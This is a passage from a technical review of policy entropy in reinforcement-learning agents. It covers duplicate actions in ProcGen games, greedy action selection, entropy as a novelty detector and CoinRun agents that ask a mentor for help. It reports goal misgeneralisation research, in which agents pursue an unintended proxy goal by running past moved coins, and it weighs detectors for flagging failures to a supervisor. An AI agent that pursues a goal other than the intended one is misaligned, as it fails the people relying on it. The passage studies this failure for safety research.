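| FruitBot | 4 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 66% | 22.89 | −2.66 |
| Miner | 5 | 2.09 | 0.72 | 66% | 5.93 | 1.17 |
| CoinRun | 9 | 2.26 | 0.93 | 59% | 5.72 | 3.28 |
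| BossFight | 10 | 2.33 | 1.37 | 41% | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| Dodgeball | 10 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 32% | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| Heist | 9 | 2.57 | 1.69 | 34% | 2.88 | 3.15 |

Between 32 and 66 percent of the raw entropy comes from spreading probability over equivalent actions. Merging those actions also changes how the games rank by entropy. StarPilot has the lowest raw entropy, but FruitBot, Miner and CoinRun all rank below it after merging.

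Raw entropy flags six of the eight games. When equivalent actions are merged separately in each state, only CoinRun and Heist remain flagged. Keshari also tried a stricter version that merges two actions only if they were equivalent in every sampled state of the game, which leaves Dodgeball, BossFight and Heist flagged.

These counts depend heavily on the thresholds. For merged entropy, Keshari kept the thresholds at the same fractions of the maximum, about 74 and 85 percent. If they had stayed at 2.0 and 2.3 nats, merged entropy would have flagged no games, because no merged average is above 1.80. Raising the lower threshold from 2.0 to 2.1 cuts the number of games flagged by raw entropy from six to four. Raising it from 1.8 to 2.2, and scaling it in the same way for merged entropy, cuts the number flagged by merged entropy from four to none. The share of entropy on equivalent actions is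 a more robust result because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

The rescaled thresholds have another weakness when classes differ in size. Suppose that all of Heist's duplicates are buttons that do nothing, which would fit its count of nine distinct actions. Seven of the 15 buttons would then do nothing, and an agent that pressed every button equally often would have a merged entropy of 1.80 nats. That is only 82 percent of ln 9, so even random play would not count as high. The trained Heist agents have 1.78 nats under the game-wide merging, almost the same as random play would have under this assumption.

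### Miner and Heist against random play

To test whether high entropy indicates a failure to learn, Keshari compared each agent's performance with that of a random player. The random player picks uniformly among the 15 buttons, on the same levels and with the same rules for counting episodes. Measuring this baseline takes only minutes.

In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect all the diamonds and reach an exit while avoiding falling boulders. The agents' raw entropy is 2.087 nats, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely buttons. Merging actions that do the same thing reduces this to the equivalent of two equally likely moves. The agents average 5.93 points against 1.17 for random play, and all six beat the baseline, so the flag was a false alarm if it was meant to show that they had learned nothing.

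In Heist, the player has to find coloured keys in a maze, open the matching locks and reach a gem. Raw entropy is 2.569 nats, 95 percent of the maximum, which is consistent with the agents' poor performance. Finishing a level earns 10 points and failing earns none, so the agents' average score of 2.88 means that they finish about 29 percent of unseen levels, compared with 32 percent for random play. The difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, but the data are too noisy to establish that the two rates are equal.

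They agree less well after longer training. Keshari trained additional Heist agents for 25 million steps, and their average return on the training levels reached 6.94, about twice the random baseline of 3.54. On unseen levels they scored 3.00, still no better than chance. Their raw entropy was 2.46 nats, still high by Keshari's threshold, although they had clearly learned something about the training levels. This entropy is an average over both sets of levels, so we can't tell from it whether the agents were more decisive on the familiar ones.

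Low entropy isn't a reliable sign of success either. BigFish has the second-lowest raw entropy, but its agents' advantage over random play isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing eight games. Most of that advantage comes from one of the two network designs.

Beating random play is also a low bar. To find out what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see the screen, and these scored 1.5 in Dodgeball. Keshari's Dodgeball agents score 1.09, significantly better than random play but worse than the agents that couldn't see.

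### When the agent always takes its most probable action

An agent can sample actions from its policy or always take the most probable one, which is called argmax or greedy selection. The two methods are nearly the same when the policy puts almost all its probability on one action. Keshari ran the same trained networks both ways. In Miner, switching from sampling to greedy selection lowered the average from 5.93 to 0.60, and all six runs scored below random play. The average also fell in Heist, from 2.88 to 0.45, and in CoinRun, from 5.72 to 3.57, but it rose in FruitBot, from 22.89 to 25.79.

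Duplicate buttons are one possible explanation for Miner's collapse. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 20 percent to each of three identical left buttons, 25 percent to moving up and 15 percent to standing still. Moving left has a total probability of 60 percent, but greedy selection would move up because that is the most probable single button.

Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities in each class, choosing the most probable class, and then pressing the most probable button in it. The new rule chose a different class of action than ordinary greedy selection in 38 percent of Miner's steps and 73 percent of Heist's. Its averages were slightly lower in both games, at 0.47 in Miner and 0.08 in Heist. It did not significantly improve on greedy selection in any of the eight games, and it was significantly worse in CoinRun, at 2.71 against 3.57.

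The more likely explanation is that greedy agents get stuck. ProcGen's rules are deterministic and these networks have no memory. If a Miner agent's most probable move runs it into the edge of the level, the picture may not change, so the network outputs the same probabilities and the agent repeats the move until time runs out. An agent that samples its moves soon picks a different one. Keshari proposes a mechanism of this kind but didn't isolate it. A simple test would be to count how often greedy agents repeat a move while the picture stays the same.

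The merged rule may also have a flaw. PPO's entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over buttons, so it favours moves that many buttons produce. *Beyond Action Entropy* (2026), a study of automated repairs to models of cell metabolism, shows that with a bonus of weight β, an option with *n* equivalent versions gets an extra preference of β ln *n* over an equally good option with one.

With ProcGen's entropy bonus of 0.01, having three buttons that all move left adds 0.011 to the value of going left. If jumping is worth 1.01 and going left is worth 1.00, the best policy under the bonus jumps 48 percent of the time and goes left 52 percent. Ordinary greedy selection picks jumping, because no single left button has more than 18 percent, but the merged rule picks left, the worse move. In Heist, if seven buttons do nothing, a nearly uniform policy puts close to half its probability on standing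 still, so the merged rule would keep the agent still for most of the episode. That would be consistent with the average of 0.08, or fewer than one level solved in a hundred, but this explanation is a conjecture.

StarPilot has the lowest entropy of the eight games, so the two greedy rules should choose nearly the same moves there, but merging actions lowered its average from 17.89 to 14.70. The drop isn't statistically significant over six runs. Keshari suspects that actions which did the same thing during random play may do different things in the situations a trained agent reaches. If so, the game-wide classes used for this test merge actions that should have been kept separate.

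### Which moments enter the average

The choice of states to average over can change an agent's measured entropy as much as training does. For the Miner agents, entropy is 2.083 nats over a uniform sample of all visited states but 1.726 over the first 1,024, low enough that they would not have been flagged. For the StarPilot agents trained for 25 million steps, entropy is 1.583 nats over all visited states and 2.145 over the first 1,024. A researcher who logged only a short window would conclude that the StarPilot agents were less settled than the Miner agents, but the full samples show the opposite.

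The measured entropy also depends on how the agent acts during the measurement, because its actions determine which states it visits. In states that Miner's greedy agents reached, the same policies have an average entropy of 1.897 nats. The networks are unchanged but receive different images, perhaps because greedy agents spend more time in places where they are stuck.

### How the training settings affect it

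Keshari used ProcGen's standard entropy bonus throughout. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, varied the bonus for PPO agents in a four-player card game where players can't see one another's hands. Without a bonus, the agent often put more than 90 percent probability on a single play, even on the opening move, where the right play was unclear. Larger bonuses kept the policy more random throughout training.

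Patwa's agents won 37.1 percent of games against the strongest scripted opponents with no entropy bonus, 43.5 percent with a bonus of 0.05 and 39.7 percent with a bonus of 0.10. Win rate therefore rose and then fell as entropy increased. Each setting had only one training run, so the differences in win rate could partly be luck, but the increase in entropy is expected because the objective rewards it.

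Something similar happens when actions are continuous. He and colleagues used two methods to train a simulated dog to stand. One rewarded the entropy of the executed action, and the other penalised extreme average commands. The average commands ended up about equally far from the limits, but the spread around them, measured before squashing, differed by 0.6 nats for each of the dog's 38 commands.

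Longer training did not change raw entropy in a consistent direction. Between the 8-million-step and 25-million-step agents, it fell from 1.79 to 1.58 nats in StarPilot and rose from 2.08 to 2.22 in FruitBot. FruitBot's merged entropy barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.72, so almost all of the added entropy was between buttons that do the same thing. A researcher watching only the raw figure might have thought that the FruitBot agents were becoming less certain about what to do.

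The longer runs also used 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that PPO can stop improving because it collects too few samples between updates, and that running more copies can prevent this. Keshari accepts that the small number of copies may have contributed to the high entropies at 8 million steps. The CoinRun and BossFight agents were clearly weaker than Cobbe and colleagues' agents after the same number of steps. The study also covers only PPO and half of the ProcGen games, so the range of 32 to 66 percent may not be typical of well-trained agents or of other methods.

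### Earlier work on redundant actions

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor had already studied duplicate actions as an obstacle to learning. They built a small four-room world in which the agent starts at the bottom right and must reach the top left within 100 steps, then added more and more copies of the action "right". As the number of copies grew, SAC, which rewards the agent for entropy over actions, stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal.

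With 35 copies of "right" and one each of the other three directions, a uniform policy has the highest possible raw entropy, 3.64 nats. But it moves right 92 percent of the time, so it hardly explores. Its merged entropy is 0.36 nats, compared with 1.39 for an even choice among the four directions.

Baram and colleagues solved this by rewarding the entropy of the next state. In a deterministic world, this equals merged entropy if actions count as equivalent when they lead to the same next state. To find duplicates without copying states, they trained a model to predict which action had led from one state to the next. If several actions were plausible, those actions were duplicates. The resulting agent reached the goal despite the duplicate actions.

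Exact equivalence is too strict for worlds with chance in them, where even one action has varying results. Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, group actions in each state if the distributions of next states they produce differ by less than a tolerance ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They proved that merging one such group changes the policy's value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

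where γ is the discount factor and *r*max is the largest reward in one step. At ProcGen's discount factor of 0.999, the bound is larger than the highest value any policy could have unless ε is below about 0.0000005. It is a worst-case bound and merging may do far less harm in practice, but it can't guarantee that actions with slightly different effects are interchangeable in a long game.

### Entropy that remains after merging

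Keshari's test lasts five steps, or a third of a second at the 15 steps per second that PyPI gives as the expected speed for a human player. Two actions whose effects first differ on the screen after that would wrongly count as equivalent. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses a stricter definition based on the structure of the whole task, under which equivalent choices must have the same optimal long-term value. That definition also covers symmetries, so going left in one state can be equivalent to going right in its mirror image.

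The test can also be too strict, because it counts two actions as different if the resulting pictures differ at all, even when the difference doesn't affect the reward. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) uses an action's causal effect to measure how redundant it is, instead of sorting actions into identical and different.

Even a perfect test would leave the entropy from choices that matter little, and merged entropy can't distinguish this from ignorance any better than raw entropy can. Suppose a Miner agent is halfway between two diamonds, can safely fetch either one first, and is equally likely to go left or right. Its merged entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, close to the Miner agents' actual average of 0.72. Grouping moves by the plan they serve would help, much as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) groups a language model's solutions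 by strategy, but someone would first have to decide which plans count as the same.

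## CoinRun levels never seen before: entropy as a novelty detector

Even if we can't tell from entropy why an agent is undecided in a particular state, entropy might still be higher on average in states the agent never trained on. That would be enough for a simple alarm, which could make the agent stop or ask a supervisor for help. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) tests this idea in CoinRun with PEOC, a detector that uses policy entropy as its novelty score.

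### The hypothesis and the test

An agent that acts well usually doesn't act at random, so training should lower entropy in the states it meets, but training doesn't directly lower entropy in other states. If every familiar state had lower entropy than every unfamiliar one, a single threshold would separate them perfectly. Sedlmeier and colleagues expected some overlap in practice, but the method is attractive because it needs no extra network or training.

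The researchers trained 40 PPO agents for 2.5 million steps, each on its own four CoinRun levels. Eight agents reached the maximum return of 10 on those levels. They discarded the other 32, since nobody would deploy them. Each remaining agent then played its own four levels for about 30,000 steps and newly generated levels for about 10,000.

The test set for each agent had about 10,000 images from familiar levels and 10,000 from new ones. The other 20,000 familiar images were used to train three comparison detectors that do not use the policy. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and tends to make larger errors on unusual ones. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to distinguish real training images from artificial outliers that another network generates.

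Sedlmeier and colleagues saved each policy after its first update and again after its last, roughly the 150th, and used both versions as detectors.

| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 (range 0.71 to 0.78) |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy of the fully trained policy | 0.63 (range 0.52 to 0.76) |

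The fully trained policy had the lowest median. Its range is also a practical problem, because someone with a new agent would have to test it on unfamiliar levels to find out whether its entropy detected novelty fairly well or performed close to chance.

### Why the early policy's success is awkward

The better version of the detector came from less than 1 percent of the way through training, when the agent had barely begun to learn the game. If entropy detects novelty because training lowers it in familiar states, more training should have improved the detector.

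Sedlmeier and colleagues found that average entropy fell during training and took this as confirming their hypothesis. But they tracked it only on the training levels. The detector depends on the difference in entropy between familiar and new levels, and entropy may have fallen on both. Training may also have made entropy vary more within the familiar levels. A trained agent can put most of its probability on one action at the edge of a chasm and spread it almost evenly on open ground, and that variation could hide any effect of novelty.

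The early policy's entropy may have varied very little, but AUROC depends only on how the values rank, so tiny differences could produce a score of 0.74. An almost untrained network could produce such differences by responding to colours or shapes that happen to be common in four particular levels. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the score, because the new levels had higher entropy for all eight agents. Either the first update already had some effect on familiar levels, or the two sets of images differed in some other consistent way. For example, an agent that finishes its own levels but gets stuck in new ones would produce images from different parts of the level. Scoring the same images with an untrained policy, or with one that had made its first update on four other levels, would help to separate these explanations.

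Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's early layers first learn general features of the game's images, which happen to be good for spotting novelty, and that later training concentrates on features that help earn reward. They did not test this explanation and left it for future work with tools for looking inside networks.

A robotics study offers some indirect support. In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) studied a pretrained robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. The study measured novelty with random network distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs and uses its error as the novelty score. When the detector used the output of the policy's vision and language component, an episode of an unsolved task scored as more novel than an episode of a solved task with probability 0.81 to 0.89. When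 it used the input to the component that produces actions, the probability was only 0.44 to 0.46. Both ranges come from the same pool of 90 tasks.

Information about novelty may therefore be harder to recover near the action output, from which policy entropy is computed. But Yardımcı compared parts of one trained network rather than early and late stages of training, and a task can be familiar to an agent that hasn't solved it.

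Even if the explanation is right, the early policy would be a separate detector kept alongside the finished agent. Its entropy would not measure the finished agent's knowledge or uncertainty.

### When the agent copes with the new level

Good generalisation should also weaken the signal. Suppose an agent has learned to jump at any chasm, whatever the background, and gives jumping a probability of 95 percent at both familiar and new chasms. Its entropy is then the same in both places, so entropy can't be used to distinguish them and the AUROC is 0.5.

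Training on only four levels gives an agent little opportunity to learn anything that carries over to new ones. Keshari's CoinRun agents trained on 200 levels and did learn something that carried over, but the entropy figures combine familiar and new levels, so they can't show whether entropy became a weaker signal of novelty.

Sedlmeier and colleagues left open what happens with policies that generalise. They wanted to distinguish states seen in training, new states that the policy can handle, and new states that it can't. Entropy gives only one number for separating these three kinds of state. If the purpose is to prevent failures, low entropy is the right result in a new state that the agent can handle, but a test that labels every new level positive counts it as a miss.

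### Benchmarks in 2021 and 2024

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) reduced this problem by keeping only altered environments in which the trained agent failed. They changed physical properties such as gravity in Cartpole and Pendulum, two balancing tasks, and corrupted the images in Pong. They compared the spread of an ensemble's outputs, used as a detector, with two methods that need less computation and get several outputs from one network. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units on each pass, and DropConnect randomly removes some of its weights.

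Ensembles did best on Cartpole and Pong, and dropout did best on Pendulum. But the main reported scores are the best of several trials, and the averages are closer. When the Cartpole pole was four times its normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its average over five trials was 0.883, compared with 0.880 for DropConnect. In Pong, the ensemble was far better on blurred images, while DropConnect was slightly better at four of the six noise levels. The ensemble's results varied less between trials, though.

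The benchmark could not have usefully included policy entropy because its agents used DQN and DDPG, neither of which learns a probability distribution over actions. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, and DDPG outputs a single action.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that tests of this kind were too easy in one respect. Researchers usually added independent noise at each step or made a constant change, such as stronger gravity, whereas a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in consecutive readings.

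To imitate this, they trained agents with independent noise and then, partway through an episode, made each noise value depend on earlier ones without changing the noise's overall size. The leading detector at the time, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), mostly failed. PEDM draws several predictions of the next state from an ensemble and uses the smallest prediction error as its score. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected only the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself.

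DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, checks the last ten observations for unusual patterns. It had the highest AUROC in 28 of those 30 tests. But on severe versions of the older faults in Cartpole, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71.

They didn't test policy entropy, but a network without memory would probably have the same difficulty as PEDM, because each noisy observation can look normal and only the sequence is strange. Averaging the entropy over several steps would not recover information that the network never received.

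Nasvytis and colleagues also measured how long each detector took to raise an alarm, which AUROC doesn't capture. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew found that PEDM had the best average AUROC of eight detectors in LunarLander, 0.874, but with its cautious threshold it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm.

### Mutual information between states and actions

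Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed tracking how closely an agent's actions depend on its situation. For states *S* and actions *A*, the mutual information is

$$MI(S;A)=H(S)+H(A)-H(S,A)$$

Here *H*(*A*) is the entropy of all the agent's actions pooled across states, and *H*(*S*, *A*) is the entropy of the state–action pairs. Mutual information is the pooled action entropy minus the average action entropy given the state. An agent that always moves right has zero policy entropy and zero mutual information. If it always moves right in half of its states and always jumps in the other half, its policy entropy is still zero, but its mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information can therefore distinguish a policy that responds to its surroundings from one that repeats a single action.

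Reid and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with PPO to reach targets, and sorted its states and actions into bins to estimate the entropies. During training, the mutual information between states and actions rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits, while pooled action entropy fell from 8.37 to 6.68 bits. Subtracting the mutual information from the pooled action entropy gives the average action entropy within a binned state, which is the closest equivalent to policy entropy. It fell from 7.53 to 3.85 bits.

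They then froze the policy, let it run for 10,000 steps and added noise. Action noise raised *MI*(*S*; *A*) by only 0.003 bits, and observation noise lowered it by 0.058 bits, about 2 percent of its value at the end of training. The paper nevertheless calls the drop under observation noise pronounced. The largest change was in the mutual information between one state and the next, which doesn't include the agent's actions. It fell by 0.80 bits under action noise and 1.83 bits under observation noise.

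Observation noise also lowered the pooled action entropy by 0.218 bits. Subtracting the change in mutual information leaves a fall of 0.16 bits within each state, so an alarm triggered by rising entropy would have missed the fault. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent falls back on a smaller set of reliable actions. Since the policy was frozen, it may simply have mapped the corrupted inputs to a narrower range of commands.

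These results come from one representative run out of four and include no AUROC or direct comparison with other detectors. The estimates are also rough, because each 2,000-step window had to cover up to about 4,000 state-action pairs (roughly 27 states and up to 150 actions).

### Where entropy stands in 2026

Neither of the two newest benchmarks includes policy entropy. After the LunarLander study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten trained policies in each. The paper's new detector, ACTI, learns to predict transitions forwards and backwards in time. It compares how well the two predictions fit, checks the result against normal play at the same time step, and averages over the last 20 steps.

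| Detector | LunarLander, nine kinds of fault (July) | Six environments, four kinds of fault (November) |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | not included | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Prediction error of a single model | not included | 0.911 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Policy entropy | not included | not included |

A version of ACTI that predicts only forwards had practically the same AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. In a test of intermediate severity, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to ACTI's AUROC.

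A single model's prediction error also beat ensemble disagreement, probably because it uses what happened after the action. Disagreement depends only on the current state and the action, and entropy depends only on the state. This matters when a fault changes the physics without changing the input. These scores aren't comparable with Sedlmeier and colleagues' 0.63, because the benchmarks used artificial faults instead of new game levels. The benchmarks' agents also used DQN or TD3, which don't learn an action distribution from which to compute entropy.

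Both benchmarks compare each score after a fault with one from the same moment of a normal run. Without this control, a detector can appear to work because its score drifts during an episode. In LunarLander, a detector based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.90 without the control and 0.54 with it. In the November study, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to find faults in the later part of runs that had none. Sedlmeier and colleagues did not match their CoinRun images by time or position, so such drift could have affected their scores.

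Researchers still use entropy for robots, but alongside a separate novelty detector. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines random network distillation with the entropy of short action sequences. Yardımcı also separates entropy from novelty. If the policy is competent in a familiar state, Yardımcı interprets varied actions there as a sign of several solutions. In a new state, the same variety means the policy doesn't know what to do.

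Yardımcı's own measurements only partly fit this interpretation. On tasks the policy had been fine-tuned for, high-entropy moments in familiar states where it seemed competent came from episodes that succeeded 22 percentage points less often than those with low-entropy moments. Success should not have dropped so much if high entropy simply reflected several good solutions, so entropy carried some information about failure even where little was new. On the 90 other tasks, most of which the policy could not solve, the difference was at most 6 points.

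## The misplaced coin: agents that ask for help too late

A signal for requesting help is only useful if it appears before the agent makes a mistake. Moving the coin in CoinRun tests this more cleanly than generating new levels, because only the coin's position changes and the agent's whole reward depends on the coin.

### Why the agent runs past the coin

The agents that ran past moved coins are the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines this as an agent acting capably in a new environment but earning little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. The CoinRun agent can still play the game, since it avoids the lava and the monsters, but it goes to the wrong place. In its training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning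 one over the other.

The paper makes "capably" precise by comparing two explanations of a run of play τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

*R* is a reward function the agent might be pursuing, *d* is a policy that isn't optimised for anything, and η is the prior weight of each. If the reward is low but the first sum is larger, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after starting from a new position, the probability was 0.07.

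The sums are intractable for a game like CoinRun, so the evidence there comes from experiments. In one, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the policy wasn't even aiming for the wall. As another behavioural check, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes asking whether the agent would act differently if the coin were guaranteed. The standard agent would still move right, so the paper concludes that it did not intend to get the coin.

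An agent that only runs right still gets many of the coins. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent that got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A script that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at staying alive, so a success rate far above zero is no evidence that an agent is looking for the coin.

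Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere. But both methods require the designer to know in advance that the coin might move, whereas asking for help is supposed to cover the changes that nobody thought of.

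### Five rules for asking

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one PPO agent on levels with the coin at the end and another, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step.

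Like Sedlmeier and colleagues, they expected unfamiliar situations to make the policy less decisive. Under one rule, the agent asked for help when entropy was high. Under two others, it asked when the probability of the most likely action was low, or when that of the action actually sampled was low. The last two rules used the logits of those actions, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

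These rules can give different results. If the policy gives moving right a probability of 90 percent and jumping 10 percent, the entropy is 0.33 nats and the highest probability is 0.9 whichever action the agent takes. The probability of the sampled action is 0.9 if the agent moves right but 0.1 if it jumps, so whether it asks for help can depend on which action it happens to sample.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds by recording each measure at every step in the training levels and taking percentiles. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asks for help whenever its highest probability is lower than it was in 80 percent of those steps.

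Each experiment covered 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking for help. Otherwise, a rule that had the agent ask on half of all steps would look better than one that had it ask on a twentieth, simply because the expert would play more of the game.

All five rules beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the expert has learned to fetch moved coins, so almost any request is likely to help, and testing the signal requires a comparison with random requests. An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than all five rules, so using entropy to time the requests was worse than ignoring the agent's uncertainty.

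### Requests at the wall

Trinh and colleagues examined the runs and found that the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. By the time it reached the wall, it had usually already made the mistake that the expert could have prevented.

They suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. That would require the network to represent the coin's absence, which is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion that it doesn't represent the coin at all. A network without memory also can't detect that a level has gone on too long.

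There are simpler explanations. In training, the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent was rarely pressed against the end wall, and that view may be unfamiliar with or without a coin. Moving right and standing still also have the same effect at a wall, so the policy may not strongly favor either.

Requests may also cluster at the wall because the agent spends so much time there. An agent that reaches the wall after 100 steps and stays until the 1,000-step limit spends 90 percent of the run there, so even random requests would mostly occur at the wall. Comparing the rate of requests per step at the wall and before it would show how much of the clustering is due to uncertainty, but the paper doesn't report those rates.

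The paper reports that a threshold set at a given percentile in training produced requests on very nearly that percentage of steps in the test levels. This makes it easier to control how often the agent asks, but it is evidence against the idea that entropy rises in unfamiliar levels. If every threshold is crossed as often on new levels as on old ones, the two sets of scores have the same distribution and the AUROC is 0.5. Averaged over whole runs, then, the policy was about as uncertain as before, and fewer requests elsewhere must have offset any extra requests at the wall. The comparison is rough because the expert's actions changed which states the agent visited.

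Late help is probably also less effective, because the expert controls only one step at a time. At the wall, the expert may take a step back towards the coin, but if the policy is confident again in the next state, the agent will run right. Near the coin, one well-timed step could stop the agent from jumping over it.

### Looking for anomalies in the input

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, a detector that doesn't depend on the action probabilities. It trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One version took the raw game image as input, and the other took the output of the agent's penultimate layer, from which the final layer computes the action scores.

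The version that used raw images barely beat the five rules, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background. The version that used the agent's own features did clearly better, about as well as asking at random. It spread its requests through the level, but they did not correlate with the appearance of the coin, which may be why it matched the random baseline.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

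They trained two helpers directly on the test levels to find out how much better an agent could do. At each step a helper chose whether the original agent or the expert would act, and it learned from the reward. This isn't practical, since a designer with access to the test levels could train the agent on them. But comparing the helpers' inputs gives some evidence about the agent's internal state.

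| What the helper received | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate-layer features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image-based helper asked for help only when the coin was present. The feature-based helper asked mainly near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Coins were often on ledges in the helpers' training data, so asking there worked well even without detecting the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture whether the coin is present, and that this is why entropy and the feature-based anomaly detector failed.

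Their conclusion is plausible. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the agent's average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while a visible coin made no discernible difference over 950 images. But the helper experiment doesn't establish the conclusion, because the helper was trained to maximize reward and could have ignored any information about coins in the features if ledges were an easy enough cue.

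The request rates don't show that the helper ignored the coin either. It asked less than half as often when the coin was present, so something in the features varied with the coin. That could be the ledges, the agent's position in the level, or the coin itself. A direct test would be to erase only the coin from a picture and see whether the helper's probability of asking changes.

The helpers' scores also complicate the explanation. Both helpers far outperformed every other method, including random asking, and even beat the expert playing alone. The feature-based helper did so using only the features that supposedly made good requests impossible. The coin's absence from those features would explain why the agent doesn't ask for help at the coin, but the features evidently contained enough other information to time requests well. Trinh and colleagues say that any unsupervised method built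 on such an agent will be fundamentally limited. That may be true for noticing the coin, but the larger obstacle to earning reward seems to have been that the detector had no information about which features mattered.

### Coin detectors in similar networks

The experiment also used only the penultimate layer. A network can detect an object in an earlier layer and discard the information before it computes an action. *Understanding RL Vision* found a feature that responded to coins in the third of five convolutional layers, in a network trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. Researchers later tested that network on levels with moved coins, and it also ran past them.

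But the two networks differ, and the feature may not be a general coin detector. The background shape that the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall, as coins always were in training. A coin in the open might activate the feature less.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of an agent that fails to act on something it represents. The network learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the top-right corner instead, even though 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese wherever it was.

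They then replaced those channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the most probable action at a fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Setting a single one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

So an agent can detect its target and still miss it. But the cheese moved around a little in training, which made its location useful to learn. Learning about the coin was less useful for the CoinRun agent, since the wall next to the coin was an equally good landmark.

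### Testing for the coin directly

The obvious next step is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a coin is present. The best data would be pairs of pictures that are identical except for the coin. Repeating this for every layer would show whether the information never arises or is lost before the agent chooses an action.

A successful probe would still need a control. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used probes to predict distances in a maze, and they scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation, on the raw coordinates and on a random transformation of those coordinates. A probe could predict the distance from any input that identified the goal, so the high scores did not show what the network had learned. Similarly, a coin probe on an early layer would probably succeed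 because that layer still contains most of the picture. Comparing it with a probe on an untrained network would help.

An intervention would show whether the agent uses the information. Researchers could run the network on a picture without the coin, replace the activations at the coin's position with those from the same picture with the coin, and measure how the action probabilities change. If a probe detects the coin but the swap doesn't change the probabilities, the network carries the information without acting on it. If the swap changes the probabilities but not their entropy, the coin affects the agent's behaviour in a way that entropy can't detect.

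Until someone runs such tests, the safest conclusion is that the coin has little influence on the agent's actions and is probably hard to read from its final features. The agent's internal state may still represent the coin.

### When entropy is right about the agent

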